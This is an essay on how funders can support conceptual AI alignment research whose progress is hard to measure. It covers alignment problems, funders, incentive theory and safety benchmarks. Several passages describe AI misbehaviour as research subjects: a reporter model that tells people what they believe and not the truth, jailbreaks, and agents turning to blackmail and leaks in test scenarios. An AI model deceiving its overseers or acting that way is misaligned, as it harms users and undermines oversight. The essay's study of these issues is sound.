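# Funding conceptual alignment research when progress is hard to measure

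## Conceptual alignment research and who pays for it

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour indirectly. They choose a training signal, such as ratings from human reviewers, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its outputs score well. A model that gets high ratings may have learned to give correct answers or answers that reviewers mistake for correct ones. Reviewers can catch the difference as long as they can check the answers, but when the model produces code or scientific arguments they cannot follow, they need some other reason to trust it.

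Empirical alignment researchers train, test or inspect AI models and report measured results. For example, one team might train a model to hide a harmful habit, then count how often a second team finds it. Conceptual alignment researchers work on definitions, theory, mathematics and arguments about alignment, which other researchers judge mainly by reasoning rather than by experimental results. The two kinds of research overlap, since a theorem can suggest an experiment and an unexpected experimental result can lead researchers to revisit their definitions. The distinction still matters to funders because conceptual projects often lack the measured results that empirical projects usually produce.

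### Three conceptual problems

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report information it holds internally even when the sensors may be wrong. In its standard example, an AI model predicts what security cameras in a diamond vault will show after a given plan of action, and the owner approves plans whose predicted footage shows the diamond in place. If a thief took the diamond and fixed a photograph of it in front of the lens, the footage would look the same. But a model that accurately predicts the footage in that case probably has some internal representation of the thief. The task is to train a second component, the reporter, to read the model's internal state and answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

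The obvious method, training the reporter on many questions whose answers people already know, can't distinguish between two very different reporters. One translates the model's internal state into honest answers, and the other predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. The person's belief is correct on every training question, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. They differ only where tampering has fooled the person, and there nobody has a correct answer to train on. A solution would be a training method and an argument that it produces the honest translator however the model represents the world. No score shows how close such a solution is, because any test consists of questions that people can answer, and the reporter that imitates human belief answers all of them correctly. The center's procedure is to propose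 a method and then look for a conceivable case in which it fails, but a proposal that has survived many such cases may still fail on the next one.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems stronger than their supervisor. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards winning. The three researchers supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. A judge with little computing time can settle only fairly easy problems alone, but two perfect debaters can lead the same judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, a far larger class that contains everything a computer could solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. This works because the debaters keep splitting their disagreement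 into smaller ones until the judge has to check only a single step.

Because perfect debaters do not exist, later work has tried to drop the assumption that they do. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that in certain forms of debate the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against a dishonest side that has exponentially more. A further theorem might show that honesty wins with high probability if the judge's error rate is below a stated limit and the question breaks into parts in a specified way. Each dropped assumption is progress, but nobody has a full list of the assumptions that would have to go before the theorem covered a real model and a tired human judge, so counting theorems does not measure how much work remains.

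Agent foundations is the study of what a goal or an agent is. In the textbook definition from decision theory, an agent chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum, over possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × U(*o*), which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by how much the agent values it. The formula assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and has a fixed function U. But an AI model is part of the world it reasons about, other people can alter it, and nobody can find U written in its code. Researchers in this area therefore ask under what conditions a physical system has a goal at all, and whether the goal would survive if the system rewrote itself. A result would be a definition with theorems about it. In 2024, for example, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that any agent that keeps performing well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment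 must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. There is no benchmark for definitions. The value of a good one becomes clear when other people build on it, which can take many years.

Part of this work can be checked strictly. A mathematician, or a computer program that verifies formal proofs step by step, can establish whether a proof is valid. A careful reader can find a gap in an argument, and a single counterexample can show that a definition is wrong. It is hard to check whether the definitions fit real systems. The debate theorems, for example, hold for the debaters they describe, but no proof settles whether training produces debaters of that kind. A funder can therefore be certain that a paper is correct and still have little idea whether it matters.

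### Ways of paying for research

Funders can deal with that uncertainty in several ways. A project grant pays for a described piece of work over a fixed period, and the funder usually chooses among applications by peer review, or assessment by other specialists. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for project grants in technical AI safety research. Regranting gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. A funding lottery picks winners at random from the proposals that meet a minimum standard. An investigator award gives a researcher long-term funding and lets them change the research plan along the way.

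Funders can use prizes to pay for results. They announce an inducement prize in advance for solving a stated problem, and award a recognition prize for work already done. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, lists both kinds in AI safety. One funder offers $5 million to $20 million to whoever starts a certain type of inspection between leading AI laboratories. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, has paid $75,000 for existing research.

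Funders use two further mechanisms to pay for organisations. One is the focused research organization, a non-profit team with a fixed life and a defined technical target, run like a start-up. The other is core funding, which supports an organisation as a whole rather than one project. An example is the three-year, $25.6 million general support grant to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation.

### The funders in late 2026

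Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August 2026, listed $3.5 billion of AI safety funding by November, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, the earliest dated 2007. The total includes Manifund's guesses for funders that do not report their donations, and software assigns most of the subject labels. Because AI safety also covers policy, security and the training of newcomers, the $3.5 billion is a rough upper bound on what donors have given to alignment. Conceptual research received only part of the alignment funding.

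The annual figures below come from Manifund, except the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, which is the funder's own count. Many of Manifund's figures are estimates. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
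| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
| Long-Term Future Fund and successor | $1.2m | $4m |

Manifund's figures for 2026 come to about $1.85 billion with three smaller funders added, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. Coefficient, until recently called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Some of the new money is for theory. Besides $160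 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, Coefficient approved $10 million to help the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has paid for most of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives. In each round, a panel of part-time evaluators recommends grants. The fund's total for 2026 is nearly double its 2025 total. Tallinn gave $34.1 million of the main round, about what the whole fund gave in 2025, and Moskovitz gave the other $29 million. The growth of the best-known alternative to Coefficient therefore came from Moskovitz, who already supplies most of Coefficient's money. He and Tallinn are also the two largest named backers of Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process.

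For years, a researcher with an unusual idea and no institution could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly made grants of $10,000 to $150,000. The fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. Its departing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and to work close to policy. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $0.9 million and had no grants on public record by November.

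Governments have announced smaller sums. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million to which companies and foundations also contribute. In the United States, two federal research agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offer university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff.

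AI companies pay for alignment research mainly by employing the people who do it, and their salaries don't appear in a database of donations. The companies also support outside researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) describes a trend towards fellowships and academic partnerships, including an Anthropic programme that offers independent researchers money, mentors and computing time. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Computing helps researchers who train models but is of limited use for conceptual work such as defining a goal.

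The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is the largest newcomer. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, while its grants that year came to about $41 million. It has since approved $1 billion in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report on its tax filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Little of this money is visibly for alignment. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of AI models along with biological threats, cyber-attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* puts the longer-term plan at $25 billion for that programme and curing diseases combined. By November the foundation had not published a list of its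 resilience grants or a way to apply for them.

### The money expected from company shares

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026, and raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a separate vehicle that will receive 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may then give it a further 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline.

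Estimates of the total differ. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) repeats a figure of $156 billion for the new fund, staff pledges and company matches. The founders' pledge and 5% of a $1.5 trillion company would alone come to about $187 billion, so the totals can't all include the same things. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI would together create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would spend around $40 billion, or four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

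No one knows how much of this money will reach alignment. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same people. The only example Anthropic works through for its new fund is AI's effect on jobs. But even a small fraction of the money would transform a field that spends under $2 billion a year, and Coefficient Giving cites the possible arrival of new donors as a reason to expand organisations now.

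By then, grantmakers' time may be scarcer than money. Hazell (2026) estimated in March, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide made AI safety grants for a living. Manifund's total for 2026 comes to between $30 million and $60 million per person when divided among them. Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its growth. A long argument about what an agent is takes days to assess properly, and a grantmaker with $50 million to place this year has little time for that.

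## How rewards for measured output change what researchers do

A grantmaker who has no time to assess a long argument can still count the applicant's papers or look up a benchmark score. These are proxies, measurable substitutes for the value a funder cares about. Applicants soon learn what a funder counts and then have a reason to produce more of it, which leaves them less time for other work.

### A worker with two tasks

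Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how strongly an employer should reward the measurable part of a job when it can't measure the rest. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, and the teacher has to divide the week between them. A researcher is in a similar position if the measured task is writing papers and the unmeasured one is working out whether the definitions in those papers fit real AI systems.

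The worker puts effort t₁ into the measured task and t₂ into the unmeasured one. The employer observes only t₁ plus some random noise, and pays a fixed salary plus a reward of a₁ for each unit it observes. The best reward rate depends on these quantities:

- B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ how much more tiring one task becomes when the worker does more of the other. Formally, they are second derivatives of the worker's cost of effort.
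- r is the worker's dislike of risk, and s₁² is the variance of the noise.

The rate that gives employer and worker the largest joint gain is

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r s₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

A worker adds effort to a task until the burden of another unit equals the pay for it. The unmeasured task pays nothing, so the worker stops when more of it would become a burden. One more unit of measured work makes another unit of the unmeasured task more tiring by C₁₂, so the worker does C₁₂/C₂₂ fewer units of it to get back to that point. The numerator is therefore the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator lowers the rate because a worker paid on a noisy measure wants compensation for the risk that luck will change their pay.

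Suppose that B₁ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5 and r s₁² = 1. Each extra unit of measured work then displaces half a unit of unmeasured work, and the denominator is 1 + (1 − 0.25) = 1.75. The table shows how the best rate depends on the value of the unmeasured work, and how effort changes compared with a fixed salary alone.

| Value of unmeasured work (B₂) | Best reward rate (a₁) | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort |
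|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/1.75 = 0.57 | +0.76 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 0.5/1.75 = 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| 2 | 0 | no change | no change |
| 3 | −0.5/1.75 = −0.29 | −0.38 | +0.19 |

In the last row, the employer's best choice would be to fine the worker for measured output. If the worker can hide that output at no cost, a fine achieves nothing, so the best rate is zero.

The formula assumes that the worker does some of both tasks without any reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom suppose that people enjoy work up to a limit and need incentives only beyond it. If the worker never did the unmeasured task, rewarding the measured one could not reduce work on it, and with the same numbers the best rate would be 0.5 however valuable the unmeasured task was. The assumption seems safe for people who have chosen careers studying what an agent is.

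If an hour on the measured task is exactly as tiring as an hour on the unmeasured one, any reward for measured output makes the worker abandon the unmeasured task. If the job is worthless without that task, the best contract is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. Some conceptual alignment research looks like this, since a flawless theorem about the wrong definition may be worth very little.

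But the two tasks may also help each other. Writing up a proof can expose a gap in it, in which case C₁₂ is negative. With C₁₂ = −0.5 and B₂ = 1, the best rate rises to 0.86. So whether a funder should reward papers depends on whether writing them competes with thinking, which is a fact about researchers that can't be derived from the algebra.

Two rules of thumb describe the danger more loosely, without estimating its size. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart was writing in the 1970s about monetary statistics, which became unpredictable once the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and distort the activity it was meant to monitor.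 Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who gave pupils answers to the state tests in 1989. In their model, however, the loss occurs even without cheating, because people do real and useful work on what is measured but neglect the rest.

### Paying for papers

In 1995 the Australian government added publication counts to the formula it used to divide some research money among universities. A refereed article earned the same amount whether it appeared in *Nature* or in a journal that hardly anyone cited. In *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that each publication earned about A$761 in 1996 and A$3,307 in 2002, after the government had moved more money into its formulas. Butler noted in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the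 individuals who had earned it.

Butler sorted the journals in a large citation index into four groups by how often their papers were cited, and tracked the universities' share of the world's papers in each group. Through the 1980s the shares changed little, apart from a 22% rise in the third group. Between 1989–93 and 1996–2000, the universities' share rose by 28% in the most-cited group, 15% in the second, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited. The formula did not apply to hospitals, government agencies or CSIRO, the national research organisation, and they had no such turning point. New universities produced less than a third of the extra papers, and staff numbers grew no faster than before.

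This is good evidence that universities responded to the payments, but weaker evidence that their research got worse, because they also published more in the best journals. A year earlier, Butler's *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* had made the stronger claim. It reported that Australia's share of indexed papers had grown by 25% in a decade, while its rank for citation impact had fallen from sixth to tenth among 11 rich countries. Butler blamed a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on publication counts. However, the fall in rank took place between 1988 and 1993, before the national formula included publications.

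Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017) redid the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that Australia had improved both its share of research output and the quality of its research, and that any effect of the funding on quality was positive. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions and looked for a way to reconcile them. Both sides measured quality by citations, which are a proxy.

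The disagreement may come partly from the choice of proxy. Gareev and Peker (2023), in *Quantity versus quality in publication activity*, studied Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. Regions that placed a larger share of their papers in top journals published fewer papers per researcher, but those whose papers drew more citations mostly published more. These correlations do not isolate the effect of any funding rule, but they help show how Butler, who looked at journals, and the critics, who looked at citations, could each find support in the same country.

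A funder might avoid the problem by paying more for papers in better outlets. Norway did this, and *Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, describes a study by Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch that compared Norway with Australia and found that Norway's impact did not fall and its researchers did not move to weaker journals. Two of Butler's critics replied in *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* that the study's own evidence contradicted its conclusion. From 1989, Spain gave researchers salary bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals in their field. Butler cites a study by Jiménez-Contreras and colleagues in which Spanish output then rose well above its long-term trend. The government got the extra papers it wanted, but a change in the national trend can't show what other work researchers gave up to write them.

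None of these governments assigned rewards at random, but a trial with Kenyan teachers did. In a randomly chosen half of 100 primary schools, teachers could win prizes for their pupils' exam results. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer reported in 2010 that scores rose on the exams that counted towards the prizes but not on unrelated ones. Teachers held more test-preparation sessions, but they were absent as often as before and set no more homework. This is close to what the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example would do, although basic schooling is very different from research.

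All this evidence averages over many people doing fairly ordinary work. A funder of conceptual alignment research hopes for a few exceptional ideas, and losing one would barely change a country's citation average. The Australian case therefore offers such a funder little reassurance, even if Butler's critics are right about it.

### Safety benchmarks as proxies

Empirical alignment researchers can also offer funders an AI model's score on a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Paying for better scores leads to safer models only if the scores measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether the scores mostly measured general ability.

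They first combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores on which the models differ most, and this sum accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared how the capability score and each safety benchmark ranked the models. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. A higher safety score always means a safer model.

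| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Sound judgement of everyday moral cases | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Helpful conversation | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts designed to get round safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Little repetition of the user's own opinion | −67% |
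| WMDP, biology | Little knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the first four benchmarks behave like additional capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on those by training a larger model and then advertise progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They add that researchers have a motive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications, but give no figures on how many do.

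Calibration research is an example of how rewards for measured output can change what researchers do. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so they can improve the score without improving calibration. On a general knowledge test, models' Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with their accuracy, compared with 20% for the calibration error alone.

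A benchmark can be useful even when the correlation is high. The property it measures may be real and may simply improve as models grow, in which case Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. Some benchmarks also have uses that a model's overall score doesn't capture. For example, researchers have used QuALITY to test debate, where the result that matters is how much the judge improves.

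Researchers have since also found that safety benchmarks often disagree with one another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. They adapted a method that Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959, which checks whether measures of one thing agree with each other more than with measures of something else. Benchmarks of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often agreed only weakly with others under the same label. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to others in their own group. Benchmarks that used another AI model to grade answers tended to agree with each other regardless of subject.

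Companies often report only one bias benchmark, BBQ, for a new model. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is "not answerable" because the text has no information about their strength. A model may choose John because of prejudice or poor reasoning, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

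Safety is less closely tied to capability in AI agents, which are models that act by using software tools. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily agents reach for dangerous tools, found only a "mild" link between general ability and safety, with a correlation of about 0.10. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models did better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but were hardly any better at resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). They were also worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), although that correlation weakened to −0.16 when the panel grew from 21 models to 40.

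Wang and colleagues also found scores that a funder could easily misread. The R-Judge benchmark asks a model to label 571 records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of them are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get 0.69 on the headline measure, a higher score than five of the 21 real models got. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, and it counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent. The small model Llama-3.1-8B was rated the safest of 18 on AgentHarm, but it was the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records in R-Judge.

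These studies examined benchmarks but did not follow the researchers who work towards them. The claim that such scores distort alignment research still rests on the two-task model and on evidence from universities and schools. Conceptual researchers have no scores to offer, so a funder who gives weight to scores will tend to pass them over. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that such selection has already drawn the field towards problems where people can show progress.

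### What a funder loses by not counting

Idleness can go unnoticed when nobody measures the work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker on a fixed salary puts in as much effort as they enjoy giving, and a reward for measured output makes them work harder. If the unmeasured work turns out to be worth nothing, the funder should have paid the 0.57 reward, and lost 0.76 units of useful effort by offering only a salary. It is hard to tell from outside whether a theorist who has published nothing for three years is close to a new definition of a goal or has given up.

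Arguing without measurement can also hide errors. For most of the safety topics they studied, Ren and colleagues set out plausible arguments for and against working on the topic, then showed that such arguments poorly predicted how strongly benchmark scores correlated with general capability. Much the same argument supports research on all kinds of hostile input, yet scores on ANLI, an older set of deliberately tricky sentences, rise with capability (a correlation of 81.5%), while resistance to jailbreaks does not. Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine-learning safety research and that measurement should replace it.

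That conclusion goes further than their evidence. They used data to test arguments about which benchmarks track capability, but no set of model scores would settle what it means for a physical system to have a goal. They also accept that speculation has helped to identify possible failures. Their result should still worry anyone who pays for conceptual work, because the arguments sounded reasonable and readers couldn't tell the good ones from the bad until somebody took a measurement.

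Counts can also help people without a reputation. When the Australian government proposed in 1999 to drop publications from its funding formula, the universities' joint committee objected and the government gave way. Butler records that over half the universities, especially the smaller ones, got more than 10% of their main formula grant through publications, and one got over 40%. The older research universities mostly got 10% or less. A newcomer to alignment who knows none of the few dozen people making grants has a similar interest in being judged on something countable.

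Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should put easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with strong rewards for the first and weaker ones for the second. A funder could pay an engineering team by results and give theorists a salary. Gustavo Manso's model of exploration also supports giving theorists a salary, because in the model people need room to fail early.

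A funder controls only some of the rewards that researchers respond to. A theorist on a two-year grant will soon need another post, and the next employer may well count papers. Butler similarly notes that Australian academics faced different measures when they applied for grants, promotion and new jobs. Longer grants would reduce the pressure to produce papers for the next employer. They would also make the funder more dependent on choosing people who would do the work without a reward, and on reading enough of what they produce to know whether they are doing it.

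## The dispute over how alignment money is divided

Wentworth's complaint that alignment has drifted towards problems with visible progress is partly a claim about where people and money go. This is hard to check because public records of AI safety funding sort grants by subject, not method. The Trace database lets users break down grants by cause area, as Manifund's *Announcing Trace* (2026) explains, but not by whether they paid for theory or experiments. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a University of Texas project on computational complexity theory under the same heading as a $37,000 grant for improving AI benchmarks. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was meant to show funders what others had already paid for, and how much, but this proved hard.

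### What the counts show

The next edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), sorts the field by research agenda. Each entry took about two hours to compile, and some give the agenda's general approach and a rough number of full-time staff. The review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. It counts more than 500 "in some sense" for iterative alignment, in which a company keeps adjusting a model's training until its outputs improve, because most of the big laboratories' product-training teams do this. Theory and experiments often share an entry. For example, a new debate method from Brown-Cohen and Irving appears beside a study of whether AI debates help people assess controversial claims. The review also acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", which probably leaves out some early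 conceptual research.

Head counts depend heavily on whether they include those product teams. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put all technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time workers in 2022, well below Arb Research's later figure for iterative alignment alone. A guide for fellowship applicants offers a guess that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, which is probably roughly right.

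Fellowships, which pair newcomers with mentors for a few months, give an early view of where the field is going. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each with research themes. Garg regards each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn. But themes don't show which methods a project uses. In SPAR's *Research Projects* (2026), a list of 137 projects, one Berkeley project on detecting signs of deception inside a model has the tags "alignment", "AI control" and "mechanistic interpretability", which a purely mathematical project could also have.

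*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) covers the longest period, recording 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as papers, grants and the founding of organisations. Its "foundations and strategy" group includes agent foundations, research on how machines could learn human values, forecasting and broad thinking about global risks. Excluding grants, this group's share of events fell from 67% in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while the share for technical safety rose to about 60%. But the group had about six of the nine events in the early period and about five of the 82 in the late one, so by this count conceptual work hardly shrank while the rest of the field grew. The author collected events from recent years in more detail and warns that the counts measure what was recorded. The grouping is also imperfect, because research on supervising stronger AI systems counts as technical safety even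 when it consists of theorems.

The same author sorted 79 grants and government programmes worth $764 million. Field-building, which includes large public programmes, accounts for $326 million, tests of AI models for about $97 million and interpretability for only $1 million. Agent foundations received more money per paper than the average direction, which doesn't fit the simple claim that theorists are underfunded. But 79 is a small sample, since Trace lists thousands of grants. The interpretability figure also excludes company teams' salaries, and a search for "agent foundations" finds few papers from before 2024 because the name is newer than the work.

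### Wentworth's selection argument

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, where he can see. The essay's main explanation doesn't require anyone to use bad judgement. In its example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, finish similar computer science degrees and each get a fellowship or a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, and Bob spends them on debate. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she has made no headway, and moves to technical governance. In other versions, she continues until she burns out or until her funders correctly see no results and stop paying. Bob has some toy results and feels that he is getting somewhere, so he continues and his funders keep paying.

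Bob's funders can see that he has made progress but can't easily tell whether it will help humanity survive, so they base his next grant on the progress they can see. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a reward changes how one worker divides their time, whereas in Wentworth's, the field can change because some researchers leave, even if none of them change how they work.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how fast this could happen. Suppose 80 newcomers arrive each year, half to work on a hard problem and half on an easy one. Each year funders renew 20% of the people on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one.

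| Year | People on the hard problem | People on the easy problem | Share on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 2 | 48 | 72 | 40% |
| 3 | 50 | 98 | 34% |
| 5 | 50 | 134 | 27% |
| Long run | 50 | 200 | 20% |

If newcomers instead chose problems in proportion to the number of people already working on them, the hard problem's share of researchers would keep shrinking towards zero. With a steady supply of newcomers, the number of people working on it would still rise slightly. The event counts in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* roughly fit this pattern, but they would also fit it if empirical research had grown for any other reason, such as the arrival of models worth experimenting on.

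The calculation doesn't include the value of the two problems, so the table would be the same if the hard one were worth a thousand times as much as the easy one, or nothing. Wentworth accepts this and says the easy problems may turn out to be the right ones. The argument is therefore a reason not to treat a problem's popularity as evidence of its importance, but it can't show that most researchers have chosen badly. For that, Wentworth relies on other essays, including *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge* by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Soares argues that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to many new tasks while its alignment fails to keep up, and that most current research neglects this danger.

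Bob works on debate, which has theorems as well as experiments. Wentworth is therefore separating hard problems from easy ones, which only partly matches the split between conceptual and empirical research. A funder who moved money to theory but still renewed grants based on visible output might end up funding many theorists to prove easy theorems.

Wentworth describes a similar filter inside companies. The head of an AI laboratory wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. If one adviser's theory implies that racing is incompatible with safety and another's can be stretched to permit racing, the company adopts the second.

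### Avoiding hard problems, and recruiting physicists

Funding is only part of Wentworth's explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, also studies eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that tampering with the sensors can make a failure undetectable, and wonders whether any method could work without accurate sensors. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start, so she goes back to an easier version of the problem. Afterwards she justifies this, perhaps by saying that work on the easier version is useful progress or that near-term AI models will solve the harder one.

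More patient funders would not help Carol, who would turn away from the problem even on a guaranteed salary. The evidence for this claim is thin. Wentworth cites personal observation and a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Participants reportedly kept adding assumptions that made the puzzle easier and insisting it was impossible without them.

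Wentworth proposes recruiting people with about the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. The degree itself doesn't matter, and Wentworth has only an undergraduate one. In Wentworth's experience, such people can see ways to approach hard problems when others can't, and nothing quickly replaces years of technical study. Wentworth blames the field's reliance on university clubs linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Wentworth also proposes a mostly separate community for the recruits, where colleagues would reward progress on hard problems.

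A funder could accept the selection argument and still reject this remedy. If nobody can show results on a hard problem within a year, a brilliant physicist will lose funding just as Alice did. The proposal works only if better-trained people make visible progress soon. Wentworth thinks they do, and points to the people at ILIAD, an alignment theory conference. A critic who later reviewed the essay on LessWrong, the forum that hosts it, says Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows, a question the programme's records could settle. Coefficient Giving is betting on a similar idea with its grant for Tsimerman's institute, but with mathematicians in place of physicists.

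### Research justified by its effects

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) gives a different reason why alignment researchers ended up improving commercial AI. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that researchers at MIRI once asked which problems they would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler, without trying to connect each result to an application. Later, people increasingly defended a line of research on the grounds that they expected it to advance alignment more than it advanced AI's general abilities.

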